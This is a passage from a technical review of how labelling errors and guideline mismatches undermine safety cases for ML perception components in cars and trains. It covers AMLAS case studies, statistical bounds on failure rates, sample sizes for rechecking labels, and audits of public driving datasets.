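They then replace all three with a single target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision combines precision and recall across the detector's thresholds for reporting a sign, and counts a report as correct only if its box reaches a chosen IoU with the label. The "mean" is the average over several classes of object, or sometimes over several IoU thresholds.

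A detector can meet a target score and still breach the requirements that the score replaces. Suppose a test includes 100 stop signs, each visible in the same number of frames, and the detector finds 95 of them perfectly and always misses the other five. Its average precision is about 0.95, well above the target, but the car would drive past five stop signs, which breaches SR1 because it applies to any stop sign.

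The link to SR3 is even weaker. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that IoU doesn't measure distance in metres. They propose to calculate distances from the video and show that an IoU too low to meet the target also breaches the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that the test is not needlessly strict, but not that it is strict enough. For that, engineers need to show that any box that breaches the limit also fails the test.

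An illustrative calculation suggests that this will often not hold. If a sign is 75 cm wide and the pass mark is 0.5, a box of the right size that is 25 cm too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5. Any larger sideways error fails, even if it is well under 1.2 metres. But a box centred on the sign and 1.4 times too wide and too high still passes, with an IoU of 0.51. A car that judged distance by the size of that box would place a sign 80 metres away at 57 metres. The pass mark is therefore about five times too strict for sideways errors and far too lenient for errors in distance.

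Paterson and colleagues require each labelled box to contain the entire stop sign, even if something obscures part of it. Annotators can do this fairly reliably because every stop sign is an octagon, so they can work out where the hidden corners are. For a pedestrian standing behind a van, they would have to guess where the feet are. RQ14 does not specify whether "the whole pedestrian" includes the hidden parts, and two annotators who read it differently would draw boxes of very different heights.

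Hawkins and colleagues recognise this problem and want the accuracy requirement to specify where the label goes on a partly hidden object. For the 50 cm limit, they suggest recording each pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway. This works well for someone waiting on the pavement, since a car would reach that part first, but the rule is unclear once the person is in the road.

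Gauerhof and colleagues apply the 10% limit to the labels, while the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues gives the same sentence as an example of a requirement on the model. The sentence covers all boxes "produced", so it can be read either way. If a project applies the limit to both the labels and the model's boxes, and measures the model's boxes against the labels, the two tolerances multiply. If a label is 10% too large in each dimension and the model's box is 10% larger than the label, the model's box is 21% larger in each dimension than the smallest possible box.

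Paterson and colleagues offer trained annotators and a random check of the boxes as evidence that the labels meet the requirement. They give no sample size or maximum error rate, so a reader of the safety case could not tell whether the check had succeeded. Their example is meant to illustrate the method, and the open questions they list include how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. Those questions matter beyond York because AMLAS has informed industry guidance, including ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI in road vehicles.

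### Labels from a simulator

One way to avoid annotators' errors is to do without annotators. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. A radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds, and a camera component then classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. If it is a pedestrian, the car brakes as hard as it can.

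Borg and colleagues adopted RQ14 to RQ16 almost word for word. The requirements were simple to meet because the simulator places the pedestrians and records which pixels belong to them. A script then draws a box around those pixels. The team ran 4,928 scenes with eight different human figures walking or running at various speeds, angles and distances.

This removes the slips of tired annotators, the disagreements between careful ones, and any doubt about whether the image contains a person. In an illustrative calculation from the published dimensions of SMIRK's camera, a person 1.7 metres tall and 50 cm wide would appear about 30 pixels high and 9 wide at 50 metres. A box one pixel too wide would exceed the 10% limit. A human annotator tracing a blurred coat against a hedge can't meet that limit every time, as a script can. For real images, a tolerance in pixels or centimetres would probably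 be more realistic than a percentage.

Even so, the simulator's labels are not always suitable. Borg and colleagues show an image in which the detector drew a sensible box around the visible part of a pedestrian but scored an IoU of only 0.3, below the pass mark of 0.5. The label was much larger, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian was visible further down. The script had followed RQ14 and RQ15 exactly by drawing the smallest box that contained every pixel of the person. This is a guideline mismatch, with the script as the guideline. It is easy to fix, since the team can change the script to ignore stray pixels and regenerate all the labels.

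In another image the detector's box was far too large and scored 0.4. Borg and colleagues point out that in both cases braking would have been correct if the person had been in the car's path. Both count as false alarms in the test, but neither would cause the hazard they call "ghost braking", in which the car brakes with nobody there. The team therefore argues that tests on single images need to be supplemented with tests of the whole braking system, in which the simulator records whether the car hits anyone.

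Simulated labels also cannot reveal what the specification leaves out. Borg and colleagues decided which pedestrians belong in SMIRK's ODD based on the human figures available in the simulator, which were adults in various clothes, boys in jeans and male road workers. The data match the specification because the team wrote the specification to fit the data. Both exclude cyclists, wheelchair users and scenes with more than one pedestrian, and SMIRK does not have to recognise anyone sitting or lying in the road. The team chose these narrow limits openly so that it could complete a whole safety case, and it warns that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car.

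Borg and colleagues also publish a table that links each data requirement to the safety requirements it supports. The table links the three label requirements to the general duty to identify pedestrians and the 50 cm limit on position, but not to the limit on how many pedestrians SMIRK may miss. This omission makes little difference in a simulator that labels everybody, but it could be dangerous in a project with human annotators. An engineer who discovered that some people had no labels would follow the table to the position tests and might not repeat the tests for missed pedestrians.

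### How much label error a rail project can tolerate

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) considers a driverless regional train, which needs labels from real images. The train's camera component marks every pixel that belongs to the track. Unlike Gauerhof and colleagues, who start from the vehicle and ask what its labels must achieve, Schnitzer and colleagues start from a list of known weaknesses of AI and seek evidence that each is under control. The list includes "inaccurate data labels".

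The team divides this weakness into three goals and turns them into five requirements that an assessor can answer with yes or no:

| Goal | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A sound labelling process | The process follows quality guidelines | Documented labelling guidelines |
| A sound labelling process | Annotators know the labelling guideline | A knowledge test |
| Measured accuracy and effect | People review more than a set percentage of the labels | A review report |
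| Measured accuracy and effect | Label errors reduce the model's performance by no more than a set amount | A comparison of two models |
| Automatic detection of errors | Staff correct or remove images that software flags as suspect | A list of flagged images and what happened to them |

Most of these requirements check that work was done. The third sets no limit on the number of errors, so a review of 20% of the labels satisfies it whatever the reviewers find. The fourth is the most interesting because it tests how much label error the component can tolerate.

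For this test, engineers take a dataset with accurate labels and make a copy in which they deliberately damage the labels, for example by shifting the edges of the track. They train one model on each version, with the same architecture and settings, and run both on a separate test set with accurate labels. If *P* is the performance of each model on that test set, the requirement is

|*P*(accurate labels) − *P*(damaged labels)| ≤ ε,

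where ε is the largest difference the project will accept. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest the mean IoU as the measure of performance. They leave ε open, for a team of safety, AI and railway experts to decide, and report no results.

The test could also help set the label requirement. If reviewers recorded the type and frequency of the errors they found, engineers could introduce the same types of error into the copy at the same rate, then increase the rate until the difference exceeded ε. The rate at that point would give the requirement a maximum supported by some evidence, which none of the road examples provides.

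That evidence would still have weaknesses. The engineers need a set of accurate labels to start with, and the result applies only to the kinds of error they introduced. An average can also hide a large failure in one condition. If 5% of the test images show track at night, and the damaged labels reduce the IoU on those images from 0.90 to 0.50 without affecting the others, the mean falls by only 0.02. With an ε of 0.03, the component passes despite being nearly useless at night. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate ε for each condition in which a failure would be dangerous.

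Schnitzer and colleagues treat systematic errors as the greater danger and aim to eliminate them, while only keeping random ones under control, but their own example shows how hard elimination is. One annotator asked to label the rails might mark only the metal, while another marks the whole track. They rightly conclude that the guideline must specify which is correct, but they do not explain how to choose. A component that looks for obstacles needs at least the space between the rails, whereas one that only follows the line might manage with the metal. If the guideline specifies the metal but the component needs the whole track, the annotators can pass their test, the reviewers can find no errors and the two models can perform equally well. The labelling then meets all five requirements even though the component ignores a person lying between the rails.

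The automatic check would probably not help either. It uses confident learning, which compares labels with a model's predictions to estimate which labels are likely to be wrong. Like Liem and Panichella's comparison of four networks, it tends to miss systematic errors in the labels used to train the model.

### When conflicts come to light

Labels can conflict with the specification at any of the six AMLAS stages. Hawkins and colleagues do not sort conflicts by stage, but the work they prescribe at each one suggests what it can reveal:

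| Stage | What engineers compare | Conflict that can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The hazards with the requirements on the component | The specification omits a dangerous case |
| Requirements | The requirements on the component with the targets for the model | A score such as IoU does not reflect the distance that matters |
| Data management | The labels with the guideline, and the guideline with the specification | Annotation errors, guideline mismatches and ambiguous cases |
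| Model learning | The model's answers with the labels of the internal test data | Labels that contradict the pattern in the rest |
| Verification | The model's answers with the labels of independent data | Differences between two sets of annotators or guidelines |
| Deployment | The system's behaviour in use with the original hazard analysis | Cases that nobody specified |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest several ways to check labels during data management. For example, at least three people might have to agree on each label in satellite images of bush fires, or a clinician might review a random sample of scans. These checks work well for annotation errors, but they reveal a guideline mismatch only if the reviewer also has the safety requirement and knows what the braking software does with the box, which is rarely part of an annotator's job.

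Some conflicts can be found by reading alone. Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections, where reviewers from the participating organisations studied a document separately and then went through it together. While inspecting the system requirements, they noticed that nothing required the component to recognise pedestrians regardless of their size or appearance, and added two requirements. An image review probably would not have revealed that omission, since every label could be correct even if children were missing from the dataset.

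During model learning, conflicts appear as wrong answers, and engineers have to work out the cause. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that fails more often on images taken in bright sunlight, and suggest collecting more such images. That is the right response if the model has seen too few of them, but if glare made the annotators miss people, more images labelled the same way would reinforce the error. It would be sensible to inspect the labels of the images the model failed on before ordering new ones, and AMLAS allows this by letting engineers return from any stage to an earlier one.

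The later a conflict appears, the more work the engineers have to repeat. Changing the definition of a pedestrian during scoping requires editing a paragraph, but changing it after verification requires a new guideline, new labels for three datasets, a new model and new tests. Engineers close to a deadline therefore have a strong incentive to call the problem an annotation error and correct a few labels instead.

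Some conflicts appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for supporting prostate cancer diagnosis, where deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly classify a case as cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map, so a doctor who relied on the map could have underestimated how far the cancer had spread. This discovery led the team to return to the hazard analysis at the first stage.

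## What label errors do to a measured failure rate

A wrong label can keep a real failure out of the count, so some conflicts go undetected in every test. The share of labels that might do this limits how strict a requirement a test can confirm.

Suppose a safety requirement allows a pedestrian detector to miss at most 0.5% of pedestrians. The test images contain 10,000 labelled pedestrians and the detector misses 30, or 0.30%. The engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate on such pedestrians is below 0.41%, so the detector passes.

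The images also show 40 pedestrians whom the annotators overlooked. If the detector misses them at its usual rate, it misses 0.12 of them on average, and its true rate stays near 0.30%. But the annotators may have overlooked these people because they were in deep shadow, which may hide them from the detector too. If the detector misses all 40, it has missed 70 people out of 10,040, or 0.70%, and should have failed. Missing 21 of the 40 is enough to make it fail.

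The measured rate is 0.30% in both cases. More images would not help if the same annotators labelled them in the same way. With ten times as many images, the true rate could still be anywhere between 0.30% and 0.70%.

### A bound on the true failure rate

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to include this risk in a safety case. Its example is a camera component that must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. A safety-related failure occurs when the component's model reports no stop sign although there is one. The probability of this must be below 0.2%, and the engineers want 99.99% confidence that it is. If the labels are flawless and the test has 100,000 images with stop signs, the model must miss fewer than 149 of them. The limit is lower than 200, which would be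 exactly 0.2%, because a model with too high a failure rate could do well on the test by chance.

The labelling-fault rate, here called *L*, is the probability that a random item's label differs from the label one would expect given the model's intended purpose. It covers guideline mismatches as well as annotation errors.

Let *F* mean that the model really fails on an item, and *R* that the test records a failure. Every real failure is either recorded or not, so

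P(*F*) = P(*F* and *R*) + P(*F* and not *R*).

The first term cannot exceed P(*R*), the recorded failure rate. The second cannot exceed *L*, because the test overlooks a real failure only where the label is wrong. Therefore

P(*F*) ≤ P(*R*) + *L*.

For this bound, Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every labelling fault conceals a real failure. They could have obtained a less severe bound by assuming that the model fails equally often on correctly and wrongly labelled items, but they reject that assumption because items that are hard to label are often hard for the model too. For the pedestrian detector, the bound is 30/10,040 + 40/10,040 = 0.70%, the same as in the bad case above.

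If *L* is 0.1%, it accounts for half of the 0.2% target for stop signs. The number of recorded misses then has to be below 64 instead of 149. This limit falls by more than half because chance has a larger relative effect on small counts. If *L* were 0.2%, no test could confirm the target, even with a million images and no recorded misses. This method can test a requirement only if the requirement allows more failures than there are labelling faults.

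The bound can be too pessimistic. If an annotator has labelled a poster as a pedestrian and the detector rightly ignores it, the test wrongly records a miss, and the labelling fault also adds to *L*. For a requirement about missed people, engineers can reasonably leave such faults out of *L* and count only those that could conceal a miss.

It can also be too optimistic if the engineers estimate *L* badly. Kläs and colleagues define *L* to include errors that all the annotators share, but the estimation methods they suggest, annotator agreement and repeated measurements, don't detect those errors. Their test requires images that all contain stop signs. If someone selects these by their labels, images with overlooked signs never enter the test, and rechecking the selected images won't find them. To find them, reviewers have to search the images labelled as having no stop signs.

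### Other demands on the same target

The target failure rate also has to cover failures that don't come from labelling faults. Kläs and colleagues allow a 0.05% chance that the car is outside its intended conditions, for instance because it has crossed into France, and assume that the model always fails there. They also lower their estimate of the failure rate to account for a monitor that flags doubtful outputs while the car is driving. In their example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, which supports a catch rate of at least 30% at their confidence level. A GPS check also detects about half of the cases outside the intended conditions.

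| What the calculation includes | Failure rate allowed in the test, flawless labels | Failure rate allowed in the test, 0.1% labelling faults |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also the monitor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also the GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The right-hand column overstates how much the monitor helps. The monitor's catch rate comes from failures that the labels revealed, but the calculation also applies it to failures that the labels concealed. The monitor may well miss a sign that both the annotators and the model overlooked. If it catches none of the concealed failures, the permitted rate in the third row falls from 0.11% to about 0.07%.

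The same arithmetic gives a requirement for the labels. The pedestrian detector's limit is 0.5% and its recorded misses account for up to 0.41%, which leaves 0.09 percentage points for labelling faults, so at most nine pedestrians in 10,000 may be unlabelled. Gauerhof and colleagues, by contrast, required a correct label for every pedestrian. The allowed number depends on how many labelled pedestrians the detector misses. If it had missed only 10 instead of 30, the upper limit on its recorded miss rate would be 0.17%, and 33 pedestrians in 10,000 could be unlabelled.

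### Correcting for imperfect labels

Instead of assuming the worst, engineers might try to calculate the true failure rate from the recorded one. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test, using a formula from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It requires the test's sensitivity, *Se*, which is the share of real cases it detects, and its specificity, *Sp*, the share of non-cases it correctly clears. If *p* is the true rate and *q* the recorded one, then

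*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*),

because the recorded cases consist of detected real cases and false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

For the detector, a "case" is a pedestrian it misses, and the "test" is the comparison with the labels. Suppose the comparison never records a miss when the detector found the pedestrian, so *Sp* = 1 and *p* = *q*/*Se*. The recorded rate *q* among all 10,040 pedestrians is 0.299%. Annotators labelled 99.6% of them, and an engineer who uses that figure as *Se* would calculate a true rate *p* of 0.30%.

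This is correct only if label errors and model errors are independent. In the formula, *Se* must be the share of *missed* pedestrians who have labels. If the detector misses all 40 unlabelled people, only 30 of the 70 people it misses have labels, so *Se* is 0.43 and the true rate is 0.70%. The formula would work with the right *Se*, but finding that value requires more than checking the labels.

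Related methods for judging a medical test against an imperfect reference have the same weakness. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two of them in simulations, and both failed when the errors of the test and the reference were clearly correlated. The method that performed better when the errors were independent leaves the new test's sensitivity uncorrected if the reference never produces a false positive. It would leave the detector's measured 0.30% unchanged, however many people the annotators overlooked.

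*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) uses a constructed example to show how large the distortion can be. In this example, the reference test, blood culture, finds only half of typhoid cases but gives no false positives. A new test that finds 80% of cases appears to find 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, because both tests tend to find the same people.

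*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence still gave much better results than treating an imperfect test as perfect. This somewhat supports using these corrections in medicine, but not for the pedestrian detector, where both assumptions lead to 0.30%.

The Rogan-Gladen formula is also unreliable when failures are rare. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid HIV test. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, largely because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people. Detector failure rates are even lower. If sloppy boxes caused the comparison to record 0.4% of correct detections as misses,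 the formula would give the pedestrian detector a miss rate of about −0.1%, which is impossible, so engineers would at least know that some of their numbers were wrong.

Researchers now use the same correction when one AI model grades another system's outputs, and they encounter similar problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by AI agents that handle transactions, in which the automated grader flagged nothing. The correction therefore gave an estimate of zero defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the correction also gives wrong estimates if grading errors are concentrated in high-risk content and the error rates come from a convenience sample.

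Measuring *Se* among the failures requires finding enough of them. In a simulation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), human labels for 20 items included only about three positives, and the estimate of sensitivity was typically off by 0.3. Even if the pedestrian detector misses 0.70% of people, a recheck of 3,000 would include only about 21 misses. The estimate also might not hold for the next version of the detector. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing such an estimate for another model assumes the grader behaves the same way for both.

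That paper also uses PPI++, a method that does not need independence. In its simplest form, engineers recheck a random sample, calculate how far the true failure rate there exceeds the recorded one, and add the difference to the recorded rate for the whole test. Suppose reviewers search a random 30% of the images and find 3,012 pedestrians, 12 of whom have no label, and the detector missed all 12. The difference is 12/3,012, or 0.40 percentage points, which brings the estimated failure rate to 0.70%. With only 12 cases, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 points. But the estimate is based on the concealed failures themselves, and engineers can reuse the corrected labels to test the next detector on the same images.

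### How many labels to recheck

Both the bound and this correction depend on a recheck of the labels. If reviewers check *n* random labels and find no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for side effects that no patient in a small trial has suffered. At 95% confidence, the limit is close to 3/*n*, the "rule of three" that *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends to drug safety staff. Finding no faults in about 3,000 labels therefore supports a fault rate below 0.1%, and finding none in about 30,000 supports a rate below 0.01%.

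| Fault rate to rule out | Labels to recheck, 95% confidence | Same, if reviewers notice half the faults | Labels to recheck, 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 920 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 9,200 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 92,000 |

The right-hand column matters for the stop signs because Kläs and colleagues want 99.99% confidence in the overall claim but assume an *L* of 0.1%. If the engineers support that figure with 3,000 labels, there may be a 5% chance that it is too low, and they can have no more than 95% confidence in the overall claim.

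These numbers apply only if the reviewers find no faults. A single fault raises the 3,000 to about 4,740. The engineers must also decide in advance when to stop, or they could keep checking until the result suits them. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that sets such rules. Under one of their plans, reviewers check 428 labels from a batch of 1,000 and accept the batch if no more than eight are wrong. A batch with 1% faults will almost always pass, and one with 3% faults will pass at most one time in ten. This is useful for checking a supplier's deliveries but far too lenient for a detector that can tolerate only 0.09%.

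Reviewers need fewer checks when the test set is small, because the checks cover a noticeable share of it. To rule out ten or more unlabelled people among 10,040, they would have to check about 2,600. To rule out even one, they would have to check 95%, so they might as well check everyone.

The calculation also assumes that faults occur independently. Klie and colleagues therefore advise sampling whole images instead of single boxes. Video requires even more caution, because an annotator who overlooks someone in one frame will probably overlook the same person in the next. Three thousand boxes may show only 50 people in 60 frames each. If the labels for each person are either all right or all wrong, the recheck amounts to 50 independent checks, and the fault rate could be as high as 5.8%.

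Reviewers also miss some label faults. Similarly, a region's cattle may seem free of a disease because the test missed it, a problem Meletis, Conrady and colleagues discuss in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024). If a share *p* of the animals is infected and the test detects a share *Se* of infected animals, the chance of finding at least one among *n* animals is 1 − (1 − *p* × *Se*)ⁿ. By the same formula, if 0.1% of labels are faulty and reviewers notice half of the faults, a recheck of 3,000 labels has a 78% chance of finding at least one, compared with 95% if reviewers noticed every fault.

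Engineers could estimate *Se* by secretly deleting some correct labels and counting how many the reviewers restore. But an annotator could see the people in those labels, so this tests the reviewers' attention, not their ability to make out a dark coat in deep shadow. For people nobody can see in the image, *Se* is zero, however large the sample. To find them, reviewers need information that the annotators lacked, such as a laser scan or later frames in which the person walks into the light.

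Rechecking only the cases where the detector and the labels disagree takes less work but gives a biased result. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of medical methods, advises against the equivalent practice for that reason. If the detector finds an unlabelled pedestrian, the test records a false alarm, and a reviewer who checks it will discover the missing label. If the detector misses the pedestrian too, there is no disagreement to review. The reviewers would therefore find the harmless labelling faults but none of the dangerous ones. Klie and colleagues likewise warn against estimating a fault rate from labels that software has flagged as suspect.

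### Tracking and redundant sensors

An engineer might object that such strict demands on single labels are unnecessary, because a car doesn't decide whether to brake from one image from one sensor. Kläs and colleagues point out that combining several sources of information makes a component's failure less likely to cause a hazard. If a detector misses 0.7% of people in any one frame, and its misses are independent, it will miss the same person in two successive frames about once in 20,000 cases. Adding a radar that independently misses 1% of people would reduce the share missed in a single frame from 0.7% to 0.007%.

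The objection is sound for random errors, and it justifies testing whether the car detects each person in time instead of counting misses frame by frame. A few incorrect boxes in a sequence of 60 frames would then matter little. Multiplying miss rates across frames is less convincing for someone in deep shadow, because they will still be in shadow in the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later. A radar may detect them, though.

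Tracking and a second sensor do not remove an error caused by the labelling guideline if all the training labels follow that guideline. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 is pushing a bicycle, and the guideline leaves the bicycle out of the pedestrian's box. The detector then omits the front wheel in every frame, and the tracker combines 60 consistent boxes into a confident estimate of the wrong outline. If annotators labelled the laser scans under the same guideline, a second detector trained on those scans will also omit the wheel. The car misjudges the outline of 0.5% of pedestrians, the same share as with one frame and one sensor, and the tests record no failure because the test labels omit the wheel too.

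Label errors don't affect a radar that reports any solid object in the car's path, because it doesn't learn from the labels. But the radar helps only if the car will brake on its report alone. In SMIRK, Borg and colleagues' simulated braking system, the camera component has to confirm a pedestrian first, so the labels still influence the decision. Engineers could test the whole system without labels by having a dummy push a real bicycle into the lane on a closed track and measuring how far from the front wheel the car stops.

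## Dataset audits and relabelling experiments

A test with a dummy on a closed track can expose a labelling error in one scene, such as a missing front wheel, but measuring how often labels are wrong across thousands of scenes requires rechecking the labels. Researchers have rechecked many public datasets and reported error rates from 0.15% to more than 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the teams defined a wrong label.

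### The first broad count

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers looked at each flagged item. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. By this rule, the average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of doodles. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the software did not flag.

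For ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8%. A majority agreed on a different label for only 1,428 of these. In 597 images they saw both the labelled object and the one the software suggested, in 293 they saw neither, and for 598 they reached no majority. Counting only the labels for which a majority agreed on a replacement gives an error rate of 2.9%. Many of the 598 images without a majority are probably ambiguous, and the 597 in which workers saw both objects point to a guideline that allows only one label per image.

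Northcutt and colleagues checked class names but not bounding boxes, so their count leaves out unlabelled people, the error that matters most in street scenes.

### Missing pedestrians in KITTI

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of German street images. Annotators drew a tight box around every human they could see in 1,497 images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. At least 11 people then judged whether each box held a real human, and at least 11 judged what that person was doing. The researchers calculated the probability that a box held a pedestrian by multiplying the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "walking, running or standing". For example, if 10 of 11 people answered "human" and 9 of 11 answered "standing", the probability would be 10/11 × 9/11 ≈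 0.74.

A pedestrian counted as overlooked if no original box touched the new one, and as badly fitting if the two boxes had an IoU below 0.5. The number of errors still depended on which pedestrians the team included:

| Pedestrians included | Overlooked | Badly fitting | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, probability at least 0.5 | 683 | 179 | 49% |
| At least 25 pixels tall, outside ignored regions, probability at least 0.5 | 228 | 156 | 30% |
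| The same, probability at least 0.8 | 97 | 109 | 19% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, outside ignored regions, probability at least 0.8 | 42 | 87 | 13% |

The error rate here is the number of errors divided by the sum of the errors and the 896 original labels. Penquitt and colleagues give 18% as their lower figure, but their counts yield 13% if only the taller pedestrians are included.

Whether the 13% or the 49% is relevant depends on the braking distance. KITTI's cameras have a focal length of about 720 pixels, so an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 metres and 25 pixels high at 49 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues required their detector to find people from 50 metres away. The lowest error rate in the table does not fit that requirement, because it leaves out adults of this height beyond about 31 metres and children 1.1 metres tall beyond about 20 metres.

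### Four datasets relabelled

A larger audit followed in 2026. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, commissioned 5,000 hours of annotation to relabel KITTI, most of Cityscapes, and parts of COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. Under the broad rule, an object of any size counted if at least half of them agreed on its class. Under the strict rule, it had to be at least 40 pixels tall with a class probability of at least 0.8. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels:

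| Dataset | Missing, broad rule | Missing, strict rule | Badly fitting, strict rule | Wrong class, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |

KITTI has by far the most missing objects under the broad rule but ties with Pascal VOC for the fewest under the strict rule. Quoting either figure without stating the rule could therefore mislead a buyer about which dataset has better labels.

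For Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, the team closely followed the official guidelines. It found no explicit guidelines for COCO and KITTI, so it inspected their labels and wrote its own rules. An "error" in those two datasets is a departure from a rule that the original annotators never saw. COCO, for instance, lets an annotator cover a dense group with one label, whereas the auditors wanted every item labelled. Labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039 and books from 1,161 to 3,218, though few of the original annotators had made a mistake. Even in Cityscapes, where labelled bicycles in the validation images rose from 1,175 to 1,872, some of the added bicycles had been inside a group label.

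The new labels have faults too. Expert reviewers searched several hundred images from each dataset for unlabelled objects. They estimated that the original KITTI labels left out 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. In Cityscapes the share fell from 11.1% to 3.8%. Wrong class names did not become rarer. The estimate for COCO was 3.9% before relabelling and 4.4% after, a difference well within the margin of error.

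Relabelling also removed objects. The team kept a label only if its most likely class had a probability above 0.5. This threshold was the main reason the number of cars in the Cityscapes validation images fell from 4,667 to 4,074. COCO's stop signs fell from 75 to 52, which Penquitt and colleagues attribute to ambiguity and inconsistent criteria. Removing doubtful objects makes a test cleaner, but a detector is no longer penalised for missing any of those 23 signs.

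### Why a check against the guideline misses a mismatch

An auditor who checks 1,000 labels of people pushing bicycles against the guideline and finds no errors can correctly report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of such labels break it. But if the guideline excludes the bicycle from the label and the specification requires it, all 1,000 labels are wrong for the braking function. Checking a larger sample against the same guideline would make the auditor more confident that the labels follow it, without revealing this error.

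The KITTI pedestrian audit has this limitation. Penquitt and colleagues asked for tight boxes around humans, so a box that included the bicycle would have counted as an error. Their question about activity also excludes anyone sitting or lying down. KITTI has a separate class for seated people, and the later audit raised the count for that class from 222 to 1,030, while the number of labelled pedestrians rose by only 64%. A manufacturer whose car must stop for someone sitting in the road could not use the pedestrian error rate to judge those labels.

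An audit can reveal a mismatch between the labelling guideline and the system's intended function if the audit's own rule comes from elsewhere. The relabelling of KITTI did this largely by accident. KITTI's makers marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects in them unlabelled, whereas the auditors labelled every visible object, and the number of cars rose from 28,742 to 46,984. Part of this increase comes from the difference between the two rules. Whether leaving those objects unlabelled is a mismatch depends on the intended function. It may be harmless for comparing detectors, but for use in a car it would need a justification, such as proof that nothing in those regions could enter the car's path in time to matter.

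### Software that searches for errors

Full relabelling is expensive, so several teams have built software that directs reviewers to the most likely errors. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a program for checking driving data. Fixy runs a detector on laser scans and joins the detected boxes from successive frames into tracks. To find objects that labellers missed, it excludes every track that has a human label and ranks the rest by how typical their sizes and speeds are of objects already labelled.

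The score is an average of log-likelihoods. In one worked example, a truck's volume in two frames has likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 and its speed has a likelihood of 0.21, so the track scores

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 ≈ −1.17.

The higher the score, the more the track resembles a real vehicle that the annotators overlooked. A reviewer then decides whether it is one.

Kang and colleagues found missing objects in 32 of 46 scenes in a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, even though a leading supplier had labelled the data. In those scenes, 69% of the top ten candidates from Fixy, their error-finding tool, were real errors, compared with at most 39% for hand-written checks. In their published summary, they report errors in 70% of scenes, which is the share of scenes with at least one error, not the share of labels that are wrong.

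To estimate how many errors Fixy misses, its developers exhaustively searched one 15-second scene from their own data. Fixy had found 18 of the scene's 24 unlabelled objects. With so few objects, the true share it finds could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%, even if the scene is typical. One of its finds was a motorcycle close to the car that was visible for less than a second and that an internal audit had missed. This is good evidence that people miss brief appearances and that tracking over time helps to recover them.

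Fixy would be much worse at exposing a bad guideline, because it learns what an ordinary pedestrian looks like from existing labels. If all of those labels leave out bicycles that pedestrians are pushing, a box that correctly includes one will look abnormal.

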